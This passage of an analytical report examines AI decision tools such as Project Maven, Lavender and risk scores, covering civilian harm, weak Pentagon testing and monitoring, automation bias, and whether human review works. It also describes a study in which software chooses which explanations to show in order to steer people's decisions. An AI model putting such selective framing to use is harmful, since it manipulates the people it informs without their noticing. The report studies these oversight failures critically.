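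Far less is known about what happens in real strikes. One of the few in which Maven's role is documented took place in October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that a 35-year-old laborer named Barakat was riding home from an olive press with two friends, about 300 meters away. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm.

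The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, it opened a second review but never released the results. Manson's book first made Maven's part in the attack public seven years later.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, but somebody still had to judge whether it was a threat. Similarly, face recognition correctly identified Jason Vernau, but the Miami police still had to establish whether he had committed any fraud. In the table of license plate readers, "a vehicle passed this point" is the most basic kind of output, but in the middle of a raid it was enough to start an attack. What the commander saw on the screen and what else he knew aren't public, so we don't know how much the detection influenced his decision. But if the software had missed the vehicle too, the attack might not have happened.

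Shabibi wrote the report with Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm. Airwars also compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the group recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

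The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which explains roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 are due to strikes being deadlier on average. Maven could have contributed to either change by helping the military find more targets or by making mistakes about them.

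It is hard to attribute the rise in strikes or in deaths per strike to Maven with much confidence. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened rules that had required commanders there to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI. The comparison is weaker still because special operators disconnected the early software, so Maven may have had no influence for part of the "after" period.

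The counts are disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child, from more than a decade of operations in Somalia. The command's internal documents listed allegations that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone. According to an article on Hiiraan Online, Airwars uses broad criteria and can therefore attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. Africa Command's figure is hard to believe, but some entries in Airwars's data may also be wrong.

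The early models were poor. Manson reports that their accuracy fell below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent, though Bot Mutiny notes that these figures may not apply to Somalia. An error rate that is acceptable for an analyst reviewing video may be far too high for a commander during a raid.

Supporters believe that better models will save civilians, and this is plausible. In August 2021 an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul, and a member of the Maven team argued that they would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Software that spots a child entering a courtyard could stop a strike. But software that makes strikes quicker to plan can lead commanders to order more of them, so total deaths could rise even if the average strike became safer. To find out which has happened, researchers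 would need to know which strikes used AI, and the Pentagon rarely discloses that.

### Who tests it

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it updated in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding.

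As a safeguard against function creep, the directive says that an approved autonomous weapon may need a new senior review if its mission or set of targets changes substantially. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, do not need that review, even when software identifies potential targets and brings them to an operator's attention. A platform on which an officer approves each target and orders each strike is therefore exempt from the strictest rules. The directive sets no minimum time for that approval and no limit on how many targets one person may approve in an hour.

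In November 2026, governments at the United Nations considered whether to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny, the definition under discussion would exclude systems like Maven, because it covers only systems that both select a target and strike it.

The Pentagon has cut back independent testing as Maven has grown. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that people outside the programs would judge weapons under realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and drop its contractors, saying it duplicated work done elsewhere. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, and called for the military to have new frontier models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry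 think the Pentagon was right to clear away old barriers, but argue that it has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's safeguards in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven as a program that detects objects in images and directs analysts to unusual activity. This description is accurate for Maven's computer-vision models but omits that the program's platform also ranks weapons for strikes.

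GAO found that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI was short of staff and direction. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the office had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February. Its coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete as of April. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the office's staffing.

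GAO also asked ten parts of the military about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), respondents for four projects said that none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and respondents for three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs. Ten projects cannot represent the 378 that the Pentagon had reported by February. But the uncertainty about monitoring is worrying, because monitoring is how the military would notice that people had begun to use a tool differently.

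### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, where Claude powered Maven's language tools. It had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept that term, and the company refused on February 26.

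On March 3 Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a "significant supply chain risk", and the department soon ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the arguments on both sides. The Pentagon argued that the law, not a supplier's terms, should limit what the military does with software it buys. Officials also worried that Anthropic could change the model or its guardrails. They said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. This made the Pentagon doubt whether the software would keep working when troops needed it.

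Anthropic replied that the episode reflected a misunderstanding, that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", and that the Pentagon was punishing it for its views on AI safety. The Pentagon's concern about reliability is reasonable for any army that depends on one supplier. But it could have addressed that concern by choosing another supplier without calling Anthropic a security risk, which is roughly what the dissenting appeals judge thought the law required.

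Courts have split over the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic because each rests on a different law. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin set aside one of them. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes CNN's report that Lin found the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and denied it due process. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority held that a supplier can pose a risk under the 2018 procurement law without any bad motive, and that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy.

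On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The Pentagon has not waited for the decision, and Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Any tests of Claude's performance in Maven do not cover the AI that replaced it.

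Anthropic's terms seem to have allowed AI to help choose targets, although the dispute is sometimes taken to be about that. The terms prohibited software from killing without a human decision, and in Maven an officer still orders the strike. On the scale from detecting to triggering, the company was defending a limit on the last step, after its model had reportedly begun to help with the step before it.

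### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's army has used two systems in Gaza that raise more sharply the question of whether software describes or recommends. One of them, the Gospel, suggests buildings to strike. Nobody seriously disputes that it recommends decisions, and the army has said openly that it produces recommendations for an analyst to check. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 a day.

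Accounts of Lavender, an Israeli military AI system, are disputed. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that the system scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. According to the report, it had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male.

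The army answered that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

A database can also be a decision recommender if officers treat its entries as orders, so the army's label does not rule this out. The main disagreement between the two accounts is whether analysts did the independent checking. Abraham's sources are anonymous, but there are six of them and they describe the procedure in detail. The army knows its own rules, but American police departments' use of face recognition has shown that a written rule is poor evidence of what people do. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many they rejected would be much better evidence.

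If Abraham's sources are right, Lavender is a clearer case of function creep than Maven. They said it was only an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war, when the army approved automatic adoption of its lists. Before the approval, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 percent had links to Hamas. At the same error rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would have had no such link. This new evaluation also did not establish whether the army could lawfully bomb the others, many of them at home with their families.

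### A plan carried out, or creep?

Maven easily meets two of the three tests for function creep: its founding memo is dated and states a purpose, and its use in strikes has grave consequences. Whether it meets the third depends on how much of that memo counts as the purpose. Ranking weapons is a new function if the purpose was to process drone video, but if it was to improve military decisions with AI, the Maven Smart System is roughly what Work asked for.

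The broader reading better fits the program as a whole. Cukor was talking about weapon systems within months, Google's employees objected in 2018 because they could see where the work might lead, and the Army tried the platform in targeting exercises before using it in a war. In Koops's terms, the change was hardly imperceptible to the people running the program. Still, Work promised in his memo to extend the technology to other areas of intelligence, not to the choice of targets and weapons. The phrase "enhance military decision-making" is also so vague that it could justify almost any later use, so it is a poor test of whether a use is new.

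The third test, whether an evaluation is missing, is harder to apply because so much is secret. The exercises evaluated whether a small team could work quickly with the platform. If anyone has evaluated how often it leads people to the wrong target, that evaluation is not public. Secrecy also limited who could object. Pentagon officials could follow every change, but Barakat had no way to know that software had played a part in the attack on his car.

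Within Maven, function creep is most likely to have occurred at the validation step. When more than half of the detections were wrong, a careful reviewer would have rejected more than half. An officer who now repeatedly clicks "accept" may be working with much better models, or may have stopped checking. The screen and the written procedure would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the Pentagon would need to compare how often reviewers reject labels with how often the labels are wrong, and neither rate is public.

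## Why do people act on outputs that were meant only to inform them?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. It could explain why a detective arrests the man a face search returned, or why an officer clicks "accept" on one detection after another. But judges and caseworkers often ignore the scores, so automation bias can't be the whole explanation. An output can also change a decision without anyone deferring to it, and an employer can require staff to follow an output they don't believe.

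### A risk estimate changes what people weigh

A judge deciding whether to jail someone before trial must weigh the risk that the person will flee or commit a crime against the harm of locking up someone who may be innocent. Supporters of risk scores often assume that a score improves the judge's estimate of the risk without changing how the judge weighs it against that harm. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) tested that assumption in an online experiment with 2,140 Americans. About half considered profiles of criminal defendants, and the others considered applications for government home improvement loans, where helping people on low incomes competes with avoiding defaults.

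Some participants saw a computer's estimate of the risk, from 0 to 100 percent, and others did not. The estimate only described the risk and came with no advice about what to do. Within each group, most participants decided cases, while the rest only estimated the risk. Green and Chen could then compare decisions made with and without the computer's estimate in cases that people considered equally risky. Asking the deciders to estimate the risk as well would have drawn their attention to it and spoiled the comparison.

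In the loan setting, seeing the computer's estimate made people's predictions more accurate and cut the average perceived chance of default from 38.5 to 24.3 percent. Rejections stayed at about 22 or 23 percent instead of falling sharply, because participants had become more cautious. When people put an applicant's chance of default at 30 percent, the likelihood of rejection was 8.7 percent without the computer's estimate and 18.8 percent with it. In Green and Chen's simulations, this extra caution raised the rejection rate by 8.3 percentage points, which canceled the benefit of the better predictions.

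Participants who saw the computer's estimate became more lenient toward defendants they considered low-risk and harsher toward those they considered high-risk. This reduced detention overall, but it reduced it more for white defendants, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 percentage points.

Participants didn't seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen the computer's estimate expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. The participants were laypeople spending about 20 minutes on imaginary decisions, and judges may react differently. But if judges react similarly, a court could change its detention policy just by adding a number to the file.

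### A match lowers the bar for resemblance

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) measured it by asking 376 volunteers to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some forms labeled each pair "same person" or "different people" and told the volunteers that the label came from a computer or from another person. When the photographs showed different people, volunteers wrongly called them a match 25 percent of the time under a "same" label, 17 percent under a "different" label and 19 percent without a label.

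The volunteers might have looked less carefully once they had an answer in front of them. Howard and colleagues checked this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish matches and non-matches (sensitivity) from how much resemblance they require before calling a pair a match (the criterion). Both measures depend on H, the share of true matches that people accept, and F, the share of non-matches that they accept. Sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), and the criterion is −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve.

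Sensitivity was 1.24 under "same" labels and 1.38 under "different" labels, a difference within the margin of error. The criterion clearly shifted, from 0.27 under "different" labels to 0.05 under "same" labels. The volunteers could apparently tell faces apart about equally well under either label, but a "same" label made them accept less resemblance as a match.

Labels attributed to a human had almost exactly the same effect as labels attributed to a computer, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's judgment than the computer's. So the effect doesn't depend on a special faith in machines. If a detective asks a colleague to confirm a match and mentions that the software has already found one, the colleague's opinion is not independent.

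People can be swayed even after committing to an answer of their own. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people judged pairs of faces, then saw a simulated system's verdict and could change their answers. They knew that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time. Its help raised their accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 percent, still well below the system's own. On the pairs that the system got wrong, people who had called their first answer a guess switched to the wrong answer 33 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for those who had felt sure.

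Expertise helps people resist wrong suggestions, but perhaps not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The researchers designed the experiment to mislead, so these figures don't measure how often radiologists make mistakes with a real product.

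### Choosing which reasons to show

The reasons software displays can also influence a decision. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant would reoffend. A simple model recommended an answer, and the language model GPT-4 explained how each fact in the profile might support that answer. GPT-4 did not know how the simple model worked, so its explanations were plausible justifications, not the simple model's actual reasons. Showing people all the explanations, or a random selection, did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the recommendation.

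In a second experiment, a program chose the comments for some participants. It worked out a target answer by combining the recommendation with a prediction of what people would have decided alone, then picked the comments most likely to move the participant toward that target. If the recommendation was "over $50,000", for example, it might mention the professional job of the person being assessed to get the participant to accept the recommendation, or mention that the person was young or divorced to get the participant to reject it.

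With this method, participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations and predicted incomes more accurately. Li and colleagues report no significant gain in accuracy for predictions of reoffending, compared with seeing the recommendation alone. The program also showed fewer comments, about three per income case instead of nearly five.

The same method could push people toward a worse answer. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use it to make judges harsher toward a particular group. A vendor could do something similar without bad intentions by testing several screen designs and keeping the one that makes customers agree with its recommendations most often. Even if every fact on the screen were true, users couldn't see what the design left out.

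### Doctors and language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with optional access to suggestions from GPT-4o, which about 70 percent consulted, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free suggestions scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

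This is good evidence that training does not make doctors immune to bad advice. But every group used AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Newer models make fewer mistakes, though doctors who rarely see a mistake may be less ready to catch one.

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Together, the two trials suggest that doctors have trouble telling when to follow such advice.

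Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. In the trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, software did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. The physicians were therefore probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, though this doesn't show how they would have handled a wrong assessment.

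### When disagreeing takes time or invites blame

Checking an output takes time that an organization may not allow. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, after seeing the system's verdict, people changed their answers on 17.7 percent of trials when they had only two seconds to view each pair of faces, compared with 14.8 percent when they had ten. They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors when they had less time, but the system made only six errors in the experiment, too few to establish whether time pressure has that effect.

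Managers can also make it safer to agree with a tool, as naviHealth did with its targets for length of stay. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a similar pressure in American immigration detention after June 2017, when the government's risk tool began to recommend detention much more often. Officers disagreed with the tool slightly more often than before, but their supervisors became more likely to overrule their decisions to release people. Officers in that position may follow the tool without believing it, in which case training on automation bias would not help.

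People can also use a score to justify a decision they already want to make. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges in pretrial hearings cited scores selectively, to justify punitive conditions. The judges had heavy caseloads and faced public scrutiny. Judges are more likely to end up in the news for releasing someone who then commits a crime than for jailing someone needlessly.

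Screen design also influences how people act on an output. Preselection keeps low-ranked applicants out of a busy recruiter's sight, and it can make the remaining judgment harder. Howard and colleagues cite a study in which people compared a photograph with eight look-alikes picked by an algorithm and were right less than 70 percent of the time. Color may add to the effect, but Howard's experiment printed different words on the green and orange backgrounds, so the influence of color can't be separated from that of the wording.

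### Caseworkers and judges who ignore scores

Child welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, meet in teams to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studies transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. The county had randomly given some teams access to a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. These teams discussed each report, looked at the score, and then made a final decision.

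The caseworkers mostly made decisions as they had before, and there was no significant relationship between the scores and their decisions. When a score agreed with them, they took it as confirmation, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw them question it. They dismissed middling scores as useless; one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a score contradicted them, they usually explained it away, often by saying that the software had information about a family's past but not about the present report.

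The researchers found only two cases in which the score changed a decision. The scores were 16 and 20, and both times the team moved toward investigating a report it had planned to set aside. In another case, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would reverse their decision not to investigate "because of the score". So even a tool that staff mostly ignore can push decisions toward investigation, if staff fear missing an abused child more than investigating unnecessarily.

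The screen also showed how often children with each score were removed, but the caseworkers discussed only the score. That could mislead them, because a score of 20 sounds almost certain to lead to removal, although only 35 percent of children with that score were expected to be removed. The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew they were on camera.

Judges often follow risk scores, but not consistently. The review *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial risk tool, 70 percent of the time. Some of those judges would have made the same decision anyway, so this figure overstates the tool's influence. In Kentucky, judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back toward their old habits, according to Stevenson (2018), cited in *Data Governance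 for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An evaluation in the first few months could therefore overstate a tool's lasting effect.

Ignoring a score does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Green and Chen cite several studies in which judges disproportionately overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher toward Black defendants than toward similar white ones. But *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, apparently by picking out relevant facts that it did not use. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a poor predictor of misbehavior before trial. Either kind of judge could produce a high override rate, which is sometimes taken as a sign of healthy review.

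### Can a human reviewer make the tool safe?

Laws and policies often deal with these problems by requiring a person to make the final decision. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do this job. Some policies restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an agency can comply by having someone approve the output without scrutiny. Others protect the reviewer's discretion, but people are often bad at judging which outputs to reject. Police in London, for example, thought a live face recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were.

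The strictest policies call for "meaningful" oversight, in which reviewers understand the tool and consider all the relevant information. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong, and research showing that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* later found, similarly, that showing physicians a model's reasoning did not reduce the harm from its misleading answers, though the estimates are too imprecise to say how large the effect was.

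Green also thinks ineffective review can be worse than none, because it makes a faulty tool look acceptable and shifts blame from the agency's leaders to front-line staff. If a tool needs frequent correction, the agency should fix it or stop using it. Green wants agencies to publish their reasons for adopting a tool and evidence that the planned human review works, and to get democratic approval before using the tool.

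Review can still work when reviewers have enough time, suitable training and evidence of their own. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of their tool's errors. In the face-matching experiments, people had only the same two photographs as the software and were worse at comparing them, so they could add little. The Douglas County teams, however, had a report about the current incident that the software did not have. A detective can likewise find out where a suspect was on the day of the crime, which could have prevented some wrongful arrests.

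Reviewers can also answer without seeing the software's answer, and someone else can combine the two. Hua and colleagues cite research which found that statistically combining independent human and computer judgments of faces worked better than using either alone. This method takes more work than asking someone to approve a match, but it avoids anchoring.

The evidence for training alone as a safeguard is weaker. The trial in Pakistan had no untrained comparison group, so we can't tell whether the course helped a little.

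Green's evidence doesn't show that human review always fails, but it is reasonable to demand proof that review works, especially when a tool's use changes. An analyst with an afternoon to study a flagged route can look up the driver's job and find an innocent explanation. A deputy who gets the same flag as the car passes has a few seconds and doesn't have that information, though the policy for both may say that a human makes the final decision.

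## Does an accuracy or safety test still hold when the tool's use changes?

A test measures how a tool performed on certain inputs and for a certain purpose, though vendors tend to quote accuracy as a fixed property of the product. When the purpose changes, some of the evidence from the test may no longer apply, even if the software is the same. Specialists in educational and psychological testing worked on this problem for decades before AI vendors faced it, because schools and employers kept finding new uses for old tests.

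### Validating a use

The psychologist Lee Cronbach argued in 1971 that researchers validate an interpretation of a test's results, not the test itself. Messick wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is "not a property of the test" but of what the scores mean and any action that meaning implies. On this view, whether a math test is valid depends on what it is used for. It may work well for placing students in their next course but poorly for evaluating their teachers, since a class's scores also depend on what the students knew when they arrived.

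Messick accepted that general evidence about a score's meaning helps in every application. But he thought an application might also need more specific evidence that the test is relevant to its purpose and useful in that setting.

Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990). He proposed writing out the reasoning that leads from a score to a conclusion or a decision, then gathering evidence for its most doubtful assumptions. The case for believing that reasoning is called the validity argument. Without one, Kane warned, researchers will collect whatever evidence is easiest to get.

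Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that validating an interpretation of test scores does not validate a use that relies on it, and that rejecting a use does not necessarily discredit the interpretation. If an insurer was wrong to stop paying on a patient's predicted discharge date, the prediction may still have been a good estimate of when similar patients went home.

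Under American testing standards, whoever adopts a new use for a test must justify it. A hiring manual from the California State Personnel Board quotes the rule that "it is incumbent on the user to justify the new use". For face recognition, the user would be the police department, which can justify a new use only if the vendor reveals enough about its own tests.

Each use of a score needs its own evidence, beyond the evidence for what the score means. Testing researchers still disagree about whether the word "validity" should cover both. Some would reserve it for what a score means and say that a use needs "justification" instead.

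### Five links in the argument

A validity argument for an AI tool can be written as a chain from input to score, meaning, decision and consequence. For example, an insurer might first use a forecast of nursing home stays to plan discharges and later use it to end payment. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to end payment.

| Link | Planning a discharge | Ending payment | Does the old evidence hold? |
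|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The record is accurate and resembles past patients' records | The same | Yes, if the patients are similar |
| Score | Similar patients typically stayed 17 days | The same | Yes |
| Meaning | This patient may go home around day 17 | This patient will not need care after day 17 | No |
| Decision | Book home care for about that date | Stop paying on that date | No |
| Consequence | A mistake means rebooking a nurse | A mistake means a large bill or going home too soon | No |

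The first two links are the easiest for a developer to test, because past records show how long people stayed. But improving their accuracy would not fix the other three.

Evidence collected for another purpose can also be weak from the start. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the mistake of interpreting observations made for one purpose as evidence for a different claim. ShotSpotter's 97 percent accuracy figure, which relied on customers' complaints, fits this description.

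### Predicting the wrong thing

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) applies validity theory to risk scores and similar tools, and describes three kinds of mismatch. In attribute misalignment, the inputs have no plausible connection to the outcome, as with software meant to predict criminality from a face. In population misalignment, the people in the test differ from those the tool will be used on. In target misalignment, the model predicts something other than what the decision-maker needs to know.

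A change of use can mean that a tool is applied to a different population from the one it was tested on, even if the city and the software stay the same. Coston and colleagues cite research on New York's stop-and-frisk program, which found that a model could have equal error rates across groups among people the police had stopped but significantly unequal rates among all New Yorkers. A fairness test on stopped people might therefore be adequate for software that officers consult after a stop, but not if they began using it to choose whom to stop.

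Coston and colleagues suggest finding target mismatches by imagining an oracle that can answer any question about the future. The people planning a tool write down what they would ask the oracle, then compare that with the outcomes in their data. An insurer planning discharges would ask when a patient will go home, and its records include good data on when past patients did. An insurer deciding when to stop paying should ask when the patient will no longer need skilled care, which can't be determined from a discharge date.

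In child welfare, an agency might want to know whether a child will suffer harm in the next year. The data may instead record whether the authorities removed the child from home, and only for reports they investigated. Coston and colleagues offer their questions for evaluating a tool as a sketch for others to develop, and they concede that no tool perfectly matches what its users want to know, because its data always come from the past. An agency therefore has to judge how much mismatch it can tolerate, and that amount may change when the tool's use changes.

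Some tools have the wrong target before anyone deploys them. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, examined ten published papers on clinical tools that analyze the text of health records. Three of the tools predicted something that did not match the stated clinical goal:

- One was meant to choose the best treatment for lower back pain. Its data recorded which treatments patients were referred to but not whether they worked.
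- Another was meant to sort ear, nose and throat referrals by a hospital's official priority rules. It learned from past decisions that had not always followed those rules.
- The third was meant to catch depression that doctors were missing in cancer patients. Its training data labeled those missed patients as not depressed.

The depression tool was built to find patients whom doctors had missed, but its labels contained the doctors' omissions. The more accurately it matched those labels, the more of these patients it would have missed.

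The developers of all three tools discussed these problems in their papers. They continued because the data could still serve another goal, such as saving time or showing that adding text improved a model. But their short descriptions of what the tools did left the problems out. The back pain paper's abstract referred to "suggesting optimal treatments", so a hospital that read only the abstract could buy the tool for a purpose nobody had tested. Ten papers on one type of tool are too few to estimate how common this is, and Kernahan and colleagues had to judge the mismatches from what the developers disclosed.

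### An invented example: one face search, two kinds of case

Suppose a police department uses face recognition only for robberies with clear video, and only when detectives think the robber has a local arrest record. The robber's photograph is in the gallery in 30 percent of these searches. The software returns the right person in 95 percent of the searches where the photograph is there (its hit rate), and wrongly returns somebody in 0.3 percent of the searches where it is not.

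Out of 10,000 such searches, the culprit is in the gallery in 3,000, and the software finds the culprit in 2,850 of those. The other 7,000 searches produce 21 false matches. A match is therefore right in 2,850 of 2,871 cases, or about 99 percent.

The department then lets patrol officers search for anyone who appears on a doorbell camera. The images are poor, so the hit rate falls to 70 percent and the false positive rate rises to 5 percent. Few of these people have a local record, so only 3 percent are in the gallery. Now 10,000 searches produce 210 correct matches and 485 false ones, so only about 30 percent of matches are correct.

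If b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false positive rate, the chance that a match is correct is bh / (bh + (1 − b)f). This formula can separate the effects of the two changes.

| | 30% of culprits in gallery | 3% of culprits in gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 99% | 91% |
| Poor images | 86% | 30% |

Either change alone leaves a match fairly reliable, so a department that reviewed them separately might approve both. The lower base rate divides the odds that a match is correct by about 14, and the poor images divide them by about 23. Because these effects multiply, the two changes together reduce the odds from 136 to 1 in favor of the match to more than 2 to 1 against it.

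A laboratory can measure the hit rate and the false positive rate for different kinds of image, but not the 3 percent, which depends on which crimes officers choose to investigate and whose photographs the department holds. The example also ignores searches where the culprit is in the gallery but the software returns someone else. Including them would make the matches even less reliable.

A match with a 30 percent chance of being right can still help a detective who has no other suspect. If the detective then finds independent evidence that is 20 times more likely to turn up if the candidate is guilty than if they are innocent, that chance rises to about 90 percent. A photo lineup adds less, because it is not independent of the search.

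### How much confidence a decision needs

The level of confidence that justifies an action depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that the candidate is the culprit. Let C_FP be the harm from a false positive (acting against an innocent person) and C_FN the harm from a false negative (failing to act against the culprit).

Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only if the candidate is innocent. Not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when

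(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). The decision threshold is therefore

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so they can be in any unit. In the invented example, quietly checking where an innocent person was on the day of the crime might do 1 unit of harm, while dropping the culprit from the inquiry might do 20. The threshold for following a lead is then 1/21, or about 0.05. For an arrest, jailing an innocent person might do 50 units of harm, while holding off on arresting the culprit might do only 10, because detectives can keep investigating. The threshold is then 50/60, or about 0.83.

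The doorbell match has a 30 percent chance of being right, which is easily enough to justify a check but far too low to justify an arrest. A vendor's cutoff might be well chosen for producing leads, but a department that makes arrests at the same cutoff is in effect taking a very different view of how bad it is to jail an innocent person.

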